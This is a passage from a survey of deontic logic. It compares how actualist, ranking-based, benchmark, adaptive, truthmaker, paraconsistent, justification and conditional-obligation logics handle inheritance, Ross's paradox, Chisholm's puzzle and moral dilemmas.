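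Whether Procrastinate ought to accept the review now depends on whether he would write it. If he would, he ought to accept, even if everyone has good reason to expect that he wouldn't. Blumberg and Hawthorne object that we could then say afterwards, "Although we didn't realize it, he ought to have accepted all along", which sounds wrong to them. It sounds less wrong if "ought" concerns the facts rather than the evidence, as Jackson intended. For the "ought" that concerns the evidence, Goble and Daniel Lassiter developed theories that compare expected values. If Procrastinate again writes only one in ten of the reviews he accepts, accepting has a lower expected value than declining, so it is false that he ought to accept. Accepting and writing is still better than anything else he could do, so he ought to accept and write.

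### Two problems for actualism

Actualism is less clearly right about Ross's letter. Suppose you are going to leave the letter on the table, which is worse than posting it and better than burning it. You ought to post it. Whether the disjunction "post it or burn it" is obligatory depends on which you would do if you did either. It is obligatory if the postbox is nearer, but perhaps not if you are sitting by the fire. Cariani (2013), in *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics*, points out that our reaction to Ross's inference doesn't seem to depend on such facts.

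A more serious problem is how much actualism gives up. Even someone who rejects inheritance might want to infer O(p∨q) from Op and Oq together. Cariani constructs a model in *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics* where this inference fails. To illustrate the model, suppose your stove is unlit, its flue is open, and the room is cold. If you lit the stove, the flue would stay open and the room would be warm. You only shut the flue to save heat while the stove is burning, so if the flue were shut, the stove would be lit and the room would fill with smoke. On Jackson's semantics, you ought to light the stove, because a warm room is better than a cold one, and the flue ought to be open, because a cold room is better than a smoky one. But it isn't true that the stove ought to be lit or the flue open. This disjunction is true in the actual world, and in the nearest world where it is false,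 the stove is unlit, the flue is shut, and the room is equally cold.

Cariani finds it hard to believe that this inference fails. Hansson wouldn't mind if it did, because his example about feeding his two children targets the same inference. But his complaint that the weaker duty is strange to assert doesn't explain why the result should depend on when you shut the flue.

Actualism also produces too many duties. Harry can go to school, play video games at home or go shoplifting, in descending order of value, and he will go shoplifting. Playing video games is better than what he will do otherwise, so he ought to play video games. By the same reasoning, he ought to go to school. Cariani adds that someone who is going to poison a hundred cats ought to poison exactly ninety-nine, and also exactly ninety-eight, and so on. This happens because Jackson treats everything incompatible with p as a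 single alternative, represented by its nearest world, so a better alternative can be ignored when a worse one is nearer.

The obvious repair is to compare p with each alternative separately. Harry then ought to go to school and has no duty to play video games, and we can again infer O(p∨q) from Op and Oq. Inheritance still fails, but Cariani proves that aggregation now holds, which removes one of Jackson's reasons for his semantics. In the chariot case, it is no longer true that Attila ought to swerve, because his swerving is no better than Genghis swerving alone.

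### Judging an act by its omission

Hansson ranks acts instead of worlds, and he derives obligations by comparing omissions. If p is obligatory, and omitting q is at least as bad as omitting p, then q is obligatory too. Thus if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, you ought not to be drunk. Equivalently, whatever is at least as good as something permitted is itself permitted. Hansson compares omissions because he rejects the rule that anything at least as good as something obligatory is itself obligatory. For example, you ought to return a borrowed car on time, and it would be even better to return it washed and with a full tank, but you have no duty to do that.

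If there are finitely many acts to compare and the ranking is complete, the rule amounts to choosing a standard. An act is obligatory when omitting it is no better than the standard. A stricter standard gives more duties, so Hansson can use different standards to distinguish what you must do from what you merely should do.

For rankings that are transitive and compare every pair of acts, Hansson proves that each of several principles corresponds to a property of the ranking. The principle holds under every choice of duties that obeys his rule if and only if the ranking has the property:

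| Principle | Property of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Aggregation | p∨q is never better than both p and q |
| Inheritance | if q implies p, then p is at least as good as q |
| K | q is never better than both p and ¬p∧q |
| Op→O⊤ | nothing is worse than a contradiction |
| (Op∧Oq)→O(p∨q) | p∧q is never better than both p and q |

The first property is plausible, because one would expect the value of "p or q" to lie between the values of p and q. The last property is implausible, because a pair of shoes is better than either shoe alone. The property for inheritance is also hard to accept. Returning the car washed implies returning it, so returning it would have to be at least as good as returning it washed.

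The table also gives part of the answer to the question about K, because aggregation, inheritance and K correspond to three different properties, which someone who ranks acts can consider separately. No such property corresponds to the no-conflict axiom. If p is at least as good as ¬p, we can choose p itself as the standard, and then omitting p and omitting ¬p are both bad enough to be forbidden. In Hansson's approach, whether duties conflict therefore depends on the choice of standard.

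One of Hansson's suggestions is to value an act by a weighted average of the best and worst ways it could turn out. With equal weights and the earlier values for the conference, staying away is worth 2.5 (the average of 5 and 0), coming unannounced is worth 3, and not giving notice is worth 4 (the average of 5 and 3). If the standard is 3, you ought to come and ought not to come unannounced, but you have no duty to give notice, so K fails. Inheritance fails as well, because you have a duty to come and give notice, the omission of which is worth only 2.5.

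This method can also block Ross's inference. Let posting the letter be worth 10, leaving it on the table 2, and burning it 0. Not posting it is worth 1, the average of 2 and 0, so with a standard of 1 you ought to post it. The only way to avoid both posting and burning it is to leave it on the table, which is worth 2, more than the standard, so you have no duty to post it or burn it. You do have a duty not to burn it. If the standard rises to 2, leaving the letter becomes forbidden, and the duty to post it or burn it returns. This result is acceptable because in this example "you ought to post it or burn it" just means that you ought not to leave it on the table.

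### Why optimism restores inheritance

Hansson considers several other ways to derive the ranking of acts from the worlds where they occur. In a maximax ranking, we judge each act only by its best possible outcome. The property for inheritance then holds, because the best way of returning the car is at least as good as the best way of returning it washed. Hansson proves that the resulting duties are exactly those that satisfy inheritance, aggregation, ¬O⊥ and the principle that something is obligatory. These principles imply K, the no-conflict axiom and O⊤, which gives us standard deontic logic (SDL). An act is obligatory when it occurs in every world better than the standard, which is the usual definition in terms of acceptable worlds. In SDL, we therefore judge Procrastinate's acceptance by the excellent review that could follow it.

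Judging acts only by their worst outcomes is no better. This maximin ranking makes contradictions obligatory and reverses inheritance, so a duty to return the car implies a duty to return it and set fire to the garage.

Hansson prefers three rankings that depend on both the best and the worst outcomes. One uses their weighted average. Another compares the best outcomes first and uses the worst only to break ties. In the third, p is at least as good as q only when p's best outcome is at least as good as q's best and p's worst is at least as good as q's worst, which leaves many acts incomparable. He concedes that the principles characterising the three logics are "unsatisfactorily complex and difficult to grasp".

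The logic of the ranking with incomparable acts deserves more attention, because it has K without inheritance. Hansson characterises it by aggregation, ¬O⊥, the existence of some duty, the principle that if p∧q is obligatory then at least one of p and q is, and a limited form of inheritance. If Op and Or are true, and q lies logically between p and r, then Oq is true. K follows:

1. O(p∧q), from Op and O(p→q) by aggregation and replacement of equivalents.
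2. p∧q implies q, and q implies p→q.
3. Oq, from 1, 2 and O(p→q) by limited inheritance.

This logic measures worlds against two standards, an upper and a lower one. An act is obligatory when it occurs in every world above the upper standard and is missing from at least one world at or below the lower standard. That is, doing everything well requires the act, and omitting it could turn out very badly. In the letter example, we can set the upper standard at 2 and the lower at 0. Posting the letter is then obligatory, and so is not burning it. But posting or burning it is not obligatory, because the only way to do neither is to leave the letter, and that ranks above the lower standard.

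This logic does unusually well on both tests. It blocks Ross's inference, and because it has K, it still implies that you ought to deliver Jane's letter to Tom and that Smith ought to perform alternative service. It can't describe conflicting duties, because aggregation would combine them into a duty to do the impossible. It also conflicts with Hansson's own verdict about the conference, because K implies that you ought to give notice. If you agree with him, you have to choose one of the other two rankings, and then you also lose the conclusion that you ought to deliver Jane's letter.

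### Ranked options and a benchmark

Cariani's own semantics, from 2013, ranks a small set of mutually exclusive options, such as those a person is choosing between. A benchmark separates the permissible options from the impermissible ones. Op is true when three conditions hold:

- Each option settles whether p is true.
- p is true in all the best options.
- Every option in which p is true is permissible.

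Without the last condition, inheritance would hold whenever the options settle the sentences involved. Inheritance fails because a weaker proposition can include an option below the benchmark. In Cariani's version of Ross's example, Joan can attend her classes, stay at home or burn down the philosophy department. She ought to attend her classes, but it is false that she ought to attend them or burn down the department, because burning it down is impermissible. Procrastinate's best option is to accept and write. Declining is also permissible, but accepting without writing is not. So he ought to accept and write, but it is false that he ought to accept. It is also false that he ought not to accept, because his best option involves accepting.

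Critics say that such theories can't account for ordinary, unspecific duties. For example, you ought to feed your pets, even though feeding them poison is a way of feeding them. Cariani replies that poisoning them is normally not among the options. If someone mentions it, it becomes one, and "you ought to feed your pets" is then false until we stop considering poison. If every option is a single world above the benchmark, his semantics reduces to the usual one, in which O means truth at all the best worlds.

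K holds in this semantics when the options settle both sentences, but it is almost useless. Every option makes either p or p→q true, so both can be obligatory only if every option is permissible. Suppose you can visit Tom and deliver the letter, visit him and keep it, or stay at home, and only the first is permissible. Then it is false that you ought to visit Tom, because visiting him and keeping the letter is impermissible. It is also false that you ought not to visit him without delivering it, because you could comply by staying at home, which is impermissible too. You still ought to deliver the letter, because the only option in which you do so is the best one. But we can no longer use K to infer this from the two instructions, since neither is true.

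Cariani's theory also has to explain why "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds contradictory. Blumberg and Hawthorne quote his later admission that critics of inheritance, himself included, have said little about such sentences.

### Danielsson's condition and an extra duty

One can also restrict inheritance to good cases instead of replacing the semantics. Danielsson proposed a rule of this kind in 2005, to keep the inference about the door and the light without allowing Ross's. As Hansen presents the rule, we can infer Op from O(p∧q) if p and q are independent, meaning that it is still possible for p to be false while q is true, and also for both to be false.

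The door and the light pass this test, but Ross's inference fails. Let p be "you post the letter" and b be "you burn it". To derive O(p∨b) from Op, we rewrite p as (p∨b)∧p and drop the second part. The rule allows this only if p∨b could be false while p is true, which is impossible. The rule blocks Prior's paradox about the thief in the same way.

Hansen shows that one more duty is enough to bring Ross's conclusion back. Suppose that you also ought to write the letter (w):

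1. Op, a premise.
2. Ow, a premise.
3. O(p∧w), from 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. O((p∨b)∧((p∨¬b)∧w)), from 3 by replacement, since p is equivalent to (p∨b)∧(p∨¬b).
5. You could write the letter and neither post nor burn it, so p∨b can be false while (p∨¬b)∧w is true.
6. You could also not write it at all, so both can be false.
7. O(p∨b), from 4, 5 and 6 by Danielsson's rule.

Hansen also tries a stricter rule that requires all four combinations of truth and falsity to be possible. It doesn't help, because you could also write and post the letter, or burn it. For Prior's paradox, he combines the duty not to steal with an unrelated duty to write a letter, and again derives that stealing commits you to adultery.

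The method is general. Suppose r follows from p, and u is an unrelated duty. Then p∧u is equivalent to r∧((r→p)∧u). When r is false, r→p is true, so the second part has the same truth value as u. As long as r can be false both when u is true and when u is false, Danielsson's rule gives Or. The rule therefore restores practically all of inheritance for anyone with two unrelated duties. It assumes that a joint duty has natural parts, but replacement of equivalents lets us divide the duty however we like.

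The rule also does not block Weinberger's inference about the piano. You could refrain from playing whether the window is open or closed, so a duty to keep the window closed and play the piano still implies a duty to play it.

### Inheritance for permitted duties

Lou Goble restricted inheritance for a different purpose, to allow conflicting duties without deontic explosion. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) describes his DPM systems. In these systems, if p implies q, we can infer Oq from Op only if p is also permitted (Pp), meaning that there is no duty against p.

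The simplest system, DPM.1, has this rule together with replacement, aggregation and O⊤. Your promises to meet Jones and not to meet him still give O⊥ by aggregation. But inferring anything from O⊥ would require P⊥, which is equivalent to ¬O⊤ and so contradicts an axiom. You therefore have an impossible duty, but no duty to burn Tom's letter.

DPM.2 also avoids the impossible duty. It has ¬O⊥ as an axiom, and it aggregates p and q only if P(p∧q) is true. Strasser and colleagues object that this still allows us to use a duty involved in a conflict. Suppose you ought to meet Jones, ought not to meet him, and ought to phone your sister. If it is permitted to both meet Jones and phone your sister, DPM.2 yields a duty to do both. Their variant, DPM.2′, requires p and q to be permitted separately, so your conflicting duties about Jones block this inference.

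None of these systems can have K as a theorem, because K and O⊤ together would restore full inheritance, but they do allow a qualified version of K. In DPM.1, Ot and O(t→l) give O(t∧l), the duty to visit Tom and deliver the letter. If doing both is permitted, it follows that you ought to deliver the letter.

Goble also wanted to exclude subtler kinds of explosion. In some logics, a conflict implies that, for every q, either q or ¬q is obligatory, even though it doesn't make everything obligatory. Two conflicting promises would then leave nothing optional. The DPM systems don't have this consequence, even if we add a duty that isn't part of any conflict.

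Logics that allow inheritance only when what is obligatory is also permitted still face Ross's paradox in its usual form. If you ought to post the letter and nothing forbids it, you ought to post it or burn it. Likewise, if the bank guard ought to know about the robbery and has no duty not to know about it, there ought to be a robbery. These inferences fail only when the premises omit the permission, and adding it doesn't make them any more sensible.

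### Assuming that there are no conflicts

The permissions also cause a practical difficulty. To derive the duty to deliver Tom's letter from Ot and O(t→l), someone using DPM.1 must first add P(t∧l). In a complicated situation, it may not be obvious which permissions are safe to add. Sartre's student ought to stay with his mother and ought to fight, and he ought not to do both, since he can't. If we add that he may stay, that he may fight, and that he is permitted not to do both, we contradict the other premises, even though the first two additions seem natural.

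Strasser and colleagues therefore turn DPM.1 and DPM.2′ into adaptive logics. In these, we may apply inheritance to Op on the condition that O¬p isn't also true, and we withdraw the conclusion if the premises show otherwise. Abnormalities are now simply conflicts of the form Op∧O¬p. Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, gives an example in which Anne and Bob are drowning and you can save only one of them. Let a be "you save Anne" and b "you save Bob":

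1. Oa, a premise.
2. Ob, a premise.
3. O¬(a∧b), a premise.
4. O(a∨b), from 1, on the condition that there is no conflict about a.
5. O(a∨b), from 2, on the condition that there is no conflict about b.
6. There is a conflict about a or about b, from 1, 2 and 3.

Line 6 follows because, if there is no conflict about a, inheritance gives O(a∨¬b). Aggregating this with line 3 gives O¬b, which conflicts with Ob. The logic uses only the interpretations of the premises that have as few conflicts as possible. In each of these, either a or b is free of conflict, so line 4 or line 5 stands and you ought to save one person or the other. The adaptive logic of Meheus and colleagues, which restricts aggregation, needed an extension to derive such a duty.

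The two kinds of adaptive logic also treat the parts of a conflicting duty differently. Suppose you ought to take the train to London and buy a ticket, but you also ought not to take the train. Strasser and colleagues don't want to conclude that you ought to buy a ticket, and their logics don't imply it. Similarly, in the holiday example, if you will visit either your own parents or your spouse's, and you ought to visit each couple and tell them you are coming, you have a duty to tell one couple or the other, but no duty to tell both. That is more sensible than telling both and leaving one couple waiting. But if you ought to attend two weddings and buy each couple a present, you only have a duty to buy a present for one couple or the other, which seems too little.

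The Good Samaritan shows the same weakness, because its premises, O¬r and O(h∧r), have the same form as those about the train. We can't infer that there ought to have been a robbery, but we also can't infer that Jones ought to help Smith.

Some results are difficult to justify. If we add to the train example that you ought to take the train, the adaptive version of DPM.2′ does yield a duty to buy a ticket. The added premise places the conflict in the train journey itself, so the joint duty is no longer suspect. A conflict can also affect unrelated duties. Sartre's student ought to pay his taxes and vote, and normally we can infer that he ought to pay his taxes. But suppose we add a premise that he ought to avoid both staying and fighting, and also write to his brother. Strasser and colleagues note that with premises of this form, neither logic yields the duty to pay taxes.

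When the premises are consistent in SDL, both adaptive logics yield exactly the same conclusions as SDL. Strasser and colleagues think any logic for conflicts should meet this requirement, because allowing for conflicts between some duties shouldn't weaken reasoning about duties that don't conflict. This is the result we want for Tom's letter, but it also restores Ross's paradox, Prior's paradox and the paradox of the knower, which arise even from consistent premises.

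### What we can no longer infer

The table compares six approaches, assuming that the duties in the premises don't conflict and that all the acts involved are still possible. "Hansson" stands for his logic with two standards.

| Inference | Jackson | Hansson | Cariani | Danielsson's rule | DPM.1 | Adaptive DPM.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You ought to post the letter, so you ought to post it or burn it | no | no | no | given another duty | given a permission | yes |
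| You ought not to steal, so you ought not to steal while reading Proust | no | no | no | given another duty | given a permission | yes |
| The door ought to be closed and the light on, so the door ought to be closed | no | no | no | yes | given a permission | yes |
| You ought to visit Tom, and not without the letter, so you ought to deliver it | no | yes | yes, but the premises are rarely true together | yes | given a permission | yes |

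In Hansen's example, if we can't infer the narrower prohibition from the broader one, a thief who knows that stealing is forbidden can still wonder whether it is permitted for readers of Proust. The first two rows agree in every column, and they must agree in any logic with replacement, because "you don't steal while reading Proust" is equivalent to "you don't steal or you don't read Proust", which makes the inference about Proust an instance of Ross's. Such a logic therefore can't block Ross's formula in general and still let us infer narrower prohibitions from broader ones in general.

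Giving up inheritance also affects permissions. Hansen imagines a traveller who may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States. With inheritance, it follows that the traveller may bring the liquor. Without it, the liquor alone might not be permitted, so a non-smoker who wants to be sure of bringing it in had better bring cigarettes too. Pp means ¬O¬p, so the inference from the joint permission to the permission for liquor is the contrapositive of an instance of Ross's formula, namely that if you ought not to bring liquor, you ought not to bring liquor and cigarettes.

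Cariani can keep the inferences about prohibitions and permissions only by giving up the definition of P as ¬O¬. In his semantics, an act is permitted when at least one permissible option includes it. If bringing cigarettes and liquor is permitted, so is bringing liquor, and if stealing is not permitted, neither is stealing while reading Proust. But an act can then be not permitted even though it is not obligatory to refrain from it. Suppose that Joan's only permissible option is to attend her classes. She isn't permitted to burn down the department, but it is false that she ought not to burn it down, because she could refrain by staying at home, which is also impermissible.

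## Logics that replace classical logic inside the obligation operator

Goble's DPM systems, Hansson's rankings and Cariani's benchmark semantics all restrict inheritance, but they keep replacement of equivalents. Some logicians think even this rule is too strong, because classical logic counts too many sentences as equivalent. The best evidence for their view comes from permission.

### Free choice permission

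The free choice principle, P(p∨q)→(Pp∧Pq), means that permission to do one thing or another implies permission to do either. Combined with inheritance, it would make any permission imply permission to do anything. Governatori and Rotolo (2019) therefore give up inheritance for permission in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*

This isn't enough. Suppose Jane says that you may post her letter. Let p be "you post Jane's letter" and r "you read it":

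1. Pp, a premise.
2. P((p∧r)∨(p∧¬r)), from 1 by replacement of equivalents.
3. P(p∧r), from 2 by free choice.

So you may read Jane's letter and post it. Since r can be any sentence, permission to do one thing becomes permission to do it along with anything else. The derivation uses only replacement, which holds in every neighbourhood model, and doesn't need K or inheritance. It also explains a puzzle that Governatori and Rotolo mention but leave to others, in which a patient with stomach trouble may eat one cookie and therefore, apparently, more than one. This follows because eating a cookie is equivalent to eating exactly one or eating several.

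The result is even worse if Pp means ¬O¬p. Smith ought to fight or perform alternative service, so he is not permitted to do neither. By the derivation above, if he were permitted not to fight, he would be permitted to do neither. So he isn't permitted not to fight, which means he ought to fight. Anyone who wants free choice as a principle of logic therefore needs a permission operator that isn't defined in terms of O.

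Governatori and Rotolo introduce such an operator. An act is *strongly* permitted when some norm explicitly permits it, and *weakly* permitted when nothing forbids it. They keep replacement, partly because without it O(p∨q) and O(¬p∧¬q) would no longer be incompatible, and restrict free choice instead. A strong permission to do p or q implies a strong permission for q if p is forbidden, and a strong permission for each if neither is forbidden. For example, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or talk, but not to talk while eating. So while you are eating, you are permitted to eat, but the rule doesn't give you permission to talk.

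The restriction also helps with Jane's letter, provided that you ought not to both read and post it. But the prohibition people accept is that you ought not to read it at all. Deriving O¬(p∧r) from O¬r requires inheritance for duties, and this step is an instance of Ross's formula. Someone who has given up inheritance for duties because of Ross's paradox may therefore still have to say that you may read the letter, as long as you post it.

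Free choice seems to need some restriction even if we never rewrite a permission. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which you are permitted to work or relax or not pay the bill, and you ought to pay the bill. With unrestricted free choice, it follows that you are permitted not to pay.

### What exactly complies with a duty

One could instead deny that line 2 means the same as line 1. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, which he applied to commands and duties in *Compliance and Command* (2018), makes this possible. It replaces worlds with states, which can be as small as the posting of one letter. The content of a sentence consists of the states that exactly comply with it and the states that exactly contravene it. "Exactly" means that every part of the state is relevant. If you whistle while posting a letter, the posting complies exactly with "post the letter",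 but the posting and whistling together do not.

Negation swaps the two sets of states. A state complies with p∨q if it complies with p or with q. It complies with p∧q if it is a fusion of two states, one that complies with p and one that complies with q. Let b be "you burn the letter":

| Sentence | States that comply with it |
|---|---|
| p | posting |
| p∨b | posting; burning |
| (p∧r)∨(p∧¬r) | posting and reading; posting and not reading |
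| (p∨b)∧p | posting; burning and posting |

The first and third sentences are classically equivalent but have different content. In 2016 Albert Anglberger, Federico Faroldi and Johannes Korbmacher proposed that p is permitted when every state that complies with it is permissible. Free choice then holds, because P(p∨b) requires both posting and burning to be permissible. Permission to post the letter doesn't give permission to read it and post it, because reading and posting it is a different state from posting it.

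The results now depend heavily on which states we distinguish. If posting the letter without a stamp is one of the states that comply with "post the letter", and it is impermissible, then you aren't permitted to post the letter. Cariani's account has the same problem with feeding a pet, since one way to feed a pet is to feed it poison.

Anglberger and colleagues count p as obligatory as long as *some* state that complies with p is required. This brings back Ross's formula, because if posting a letter is required, the required state also complies with "post it or burn it", which is therefore obligatory too. The formula does less harm than in standard deontic logic (SDL), since you are permitted to post or burn the letter only if burning it is permissible. But this means that something can be obligatory without being permitted.

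Fine's notion of a part can also block Ross's formula. One content is part of another if every state that complies with the whole contains a state that complies with the part, and every state that complies with the part is contained in one that complies with the whole. If duties pass only to their parts, a duty to close the door and turn on the light still implies a duty to close the door. But a duty to post a letter does not imply a duty to post it or burn it, because "post it or burn it" is not part of "post it": no posting contains a burning. Prior's formula fails for the same reason.

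This also supplies the natural parts that Danielsson's rule needed. Hansen defeated that rule by rewriting a duty to post one letter and write another so that "post it or burn it" became one of its conjuncts. The rewriting changes which states comply with the duty, so it is no longer allowed.

The inference from O(t∧l) to Ol, which we need for Tom's letter, is valid, but K fails if we allow impossible states. Aggregation combines Ot and O(t→l) into a duty with which two states comply. In one, you visit Tom and deliver the letter. In the other, which is impossible, you visit Tom and don't visit him. That state doesn't contain a delivery, so we can't infer Ol. If we discard impossible states, we can infer Ol, and the argument that Smith ought to perform alternative service also works. Conflicting promises to meet Jones and to avoid him still don't make everything obligatory, because burning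 Tom's letter, for example, is not part of doing either.

So a truthmaker logic of this kind can handle Ross's letter well and still yield the conclusion about Tom's. It doesn't solve the Good Samaritan paradox, because the robbery is part of helping a robbery victim, or the problem of Weinberger's piano, because playing is part of playing with the window closed. It also loses the inference from "you ought not to steal" to "you ought not to steal while reading Proust", because refraining from reading Proust complies with the second prohibition but isn't part of refraining from stealing. We can still infer that stealing while reading Proust is not permitted, if every part of a permissible state is permissible.

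### Weakening negation

Critics also object that classical logic lets a contradiction imply everything. Relevant logics require the premises of an inference to bear on its conclusion, so they reject the step from j∧¬j to an unrelated q. Alan Ross Anderson, who had defined duty in terms of sanctions, turned to relevant implication in 1967 to repair that definition. If we limit inheritance to relevant consequences, two conflicting promises about Jones no longer make everything obligatory. Ross's formula can still be derived, since the usual relevant logics allow the step from p to p∨q, but the Smith argument fails because they reject the step from f∨s and ¬f to s.

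Paraconsistent logics also stop contradictions from implying everything, often by weakening negation alone. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox* (Coniglio and Peron, 2009) compares several later ones. One of these, DmbC, keeps K, necessitation and the models of acceptable worlds. In DmbC, ¬p must be true wherever p is false, but it can also be true where p is true.

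A model with a single world, acceptable from itself, shows that the two promises don't make q obligatory. At that world, j and ¬j are both true and q is false, so Oj and O¬j are true and Oq is false. Aggregation still gives O(j∧¬j), but inheritance doesn't then give Oq, because (j∧¬j)→q is false at this world. The derivation that used K without inheritance also fails, because ¬j is no longer equivalent to j→(¬j∧q).

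DmbC also has an operator that marks a sentence as consistent. From p, ¬p and the claim that p is consistent, everything follows. With this operator we can define a second negation, ∼p, which is true exactly when p is false. Op and O∼p can't both be true in this logic. So to describe the promises consistently, we have to write your promise to Smith with the weak negation, ¬, and accept that in every acceptable world you both meet Jones and don't. It is hard to see what such a world would be like, or why it should be acceptable.

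K and necessitation still yield inheritance, so Ross's formula still holds, and we can still infer that there ought to have been a robbery. But that conclusion no longer contradicts O¬r. Prior's formula fails for the weak negation, because ¬p doesn't imply p→q. K still implies that you ought to deliver Tom's letter. But if Smith's religious duty not to fight uses only the weak negation, we can't conclude that he ought to perform alternative service.

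More strangely, DmbC also loses the equivalence of ¬(p∧q) and ¬(q∧p), even though p∧q and q∧p imply each other. So if you ought not to drink and drive, it doesn't follow that you ought not to drive and drink.

### Chisholm's sentences again

Coniglio and Peron use a version of Chisholm's sentences in which John ought not to get Suzy Mae pregnant. If he doesn't, he ought not to marry her, and if he does, he ought to marry her. He does get her pregnant. SDL allows only four translations of these sentences, none of them satisfactory. DmbC has two negations, so it allows twelve. Coniglio and Peron find that the sentences are independent in nine of the twelve, none of which makes everything obligatory. Of these nine, four imply only that John ought to marry Suzy Mae, one implies only that he ought not to, two imply both, and two imply neither.

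They also consider a logic, SDmbC, that still rules out conflicting duties and weakens negation only outside O. It leaves one acceptable translation, which has both conditionals in narrow scope and implies that John ought to marry Suzy Mae. This is impressive at first sight, because no change to the principles for O could make the narrow-scope sentences independent. In SDmbC, John's getting her pregnant doesn't exclude his also not getting her pregnant, so the conditional about what he ought to do if he doesn't get her pregnant is no longer trivially true.

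Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, accept that these solutions work formally but find them philosophically unsatisfactory. In their view, Chisholm's puzzle concerns how duties relate to conditionals, and a solution should explain what we misunderstood about that relation. Coniglio and Peron call O¬p a *prima facie* prohibition and O∼p a strong one. Vaz and Maruchi reply that every duty in Chisholm's story is a duty all things considered, so the distinction doesn't apply. This objection seems right. Nothing in the story suggests that John both does and doesn't get Suzy Mae pregnant, or that a man who stays at home is also on his way to his neighbours.

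### Moral dilemmas

Vaz and Maruchi think that paraconsistent logics are better suited to real conflicts of duty. Their example is Sophie, a prisoner in a concentration camp whose two children will be killed unless she chooses one to save. Her situation leads to a contradiction by the same two arguments as Ada's conflict between the circus and the committee meeting.

Vaz and Maruchi recommend a logic called DPI, which has K and necessitation but no no-conflict axiom. Its only consistency operator marks sentences whose duties are consistent, not consistent sentences in general. They interpret the operator applied to p as meaning that p describes an action in a situation without a dilemma. In such a situation, Op and O¬p together make everything obligatory. Sophie does face a dilemma about saving her daughter, so she can have a duty to save her and a duty not to without acquiring unrelated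 duties. Someone who denies that there are dilemmas can add an axiom that no situation contains one.

DPI makes it surprisingly hard to derive Sophie's conflict, however. As Vaz and Maruchi point out, the step from "not both" to "if one, then not the other" is invalid in these logics. We would need that step to argue that Sophie can't save both children, so if she saves her son she doesn't save her daughter, and since she ought to save her son, she ought not to save her daughter. Without it, O¬d, the duty not to save the daughter, has to be a premise. That premise is doubtful, because Sophie's duty is to save her son.

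If we add that "ought" implies "can", aggregation implies that Sophie can save both children, although she can't. Vaz and Maruchi accept that this would be a true contradiction in the world and not a gap in our knowledge. Few people who believe in moral dilemmas will want to accept a true contradiction when they could give up aggregation instead.

Vaz and Coniglio (2025), in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, apply da Costa and Carnielli's system to dilemmas of different strengths. In one, a friend offers you a ticket to what may be a favourite band's last concert, but you have a class that evening and might fail the course if you miss it. The system allows this conflict if we write the prohibition with the weak negation. They think Sophie's dilemma needs the strong negation, which makes everything obligatory. They therefore propose a hierarchy of logics. The first system's strong negation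 no longer causes explosion in the higher logics, though each of these has a still stronger negation that does. They leave open whether such differences matter in real situations. This is doubtful, since "not saving" is no stronger a negation than "not attending", and Sophie's choice is worse than a missed concert because of what is at stake.

All these logics have K because they use acceptable worlds. In *Modal Extensions for CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics*, Vaz Silva and Skurt (2026) make K and aggregation optional by combining a very weak negation with neighbourhood models. Each sentence has a set of worlds where it is true and an independent set where its negation is true, so the two sets can overlap and some worlds can be in neither. Their basic logic assumes little about O beyond replacement. Like Pacuit's notes, they mistakenly treat K as equivalent to inheritance and aggregation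 together.

Vaz Silva and Skurt's framework lets someone drop aggregation and so avoid a duty to save both children, but Chellas's logic already does this with classical negation. A weaker negation is useful only to someone who wants to keep the principles that make dilemmas contradictory. Vaz Silva and Skurt acknowledge that this has a serious drawback, because one then has to accept the contradictions.

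### Attaching duties to reasons

Justification logic keeps negation as it is but adds reasons to statements of duty. Instead of Op it has formulas such as x:p, which means that p is obligatory because of reason x. In a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021), edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues, Federico Faroldi, Meghdad Ghari, Eveline Lehmann and Thomas Studer use it to distinguish conflicting duties from impossible ones. If x is your promise to Jones and y your promise to Smith, your duties are x:j and y:¬j. These are consistent, because their no-conflict axiom rules out only a single reason that requires both a sentence and its negation.

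K becomes a rule for combining reasons. If x is a reason for p→q and y is a reason for p, the compound reason x·y is a reason for q. Your duty to deliver Tom's letter follows, and the compound reason shows that this duty comes from both the instruction about the letter and the duty to visit. Chisholm's contradiction also disappears, because Jones ought to tell his neighbours for one reason and ought not to for another. The logic doesn't determine which reason he should act on.

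Many justification logics also have a sum, x+y, which is a reason for whatever x or y is a reason for. The sum would undo the separation, since it would require you both to meet Jones and not to meet him. Faroldi and colleagues therefore leave it out of one of their systems.

Necessitation becomes a choice about which logical axioms have reasons. If all of them do, then every tautology has one. If z is a reason for j→(¬j→q), then (z·x)·y is a reason for q, whatever q is, so your two promises again give you some reason to do anything. Keeping the promises apart therefore doesn't prevent deontic explosion unless we also deny that there is a reason for this tautology.

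The same method blocks Ross's formula. Without a reason for p→(p∨b), we can't get from a reason for posting the letter to a reason for posting it or burning it. This solution was hard to use because, for most earlier semantics, logics in which no reason requires a contradiction were complete only if every axiom had a reason. The semantics that Faroldi and colleagues propose removes this restriction.

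But the obligations we can derive then depend mostly on the choice of axioms. To derive that you ought to close the door from the premise that you ought to close it and turn on the light, we need a reason for (p∧q)→p. The same formula takes us from the obligation to help a robbery victim to the conclusion that there ought to have been a robbery. We can supply a reason for one instance and withhold it from the other, but only because we have already decided which conclusion we want.

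## Logics of conditional obligation

Chisholm's story about Jones and his neighbours suggests another kind of repair. Both ways of writing "if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming" use the material conditional, and no weakening of K, inheritance or aggregation makes either a good translation. One popular solution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a two-place operator, O(q|p), which means that q is obligatory given p. Unconditional duties are then a special case, since Op is short for O(p|⊤).

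### The best worlds under a condition

Bengt Hansson (not the Sven Ove Hansson of the earlier sections) gave this operator its best-known semantics in 1969. We rank worlds from better to worse, and O(q|p) is true when q is true at all the best worlds where p is true. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent 2026) lists van Fraassen, David Lewis, Åqvist, Goble and Angelika Kratzer among those who later developed similar systems.

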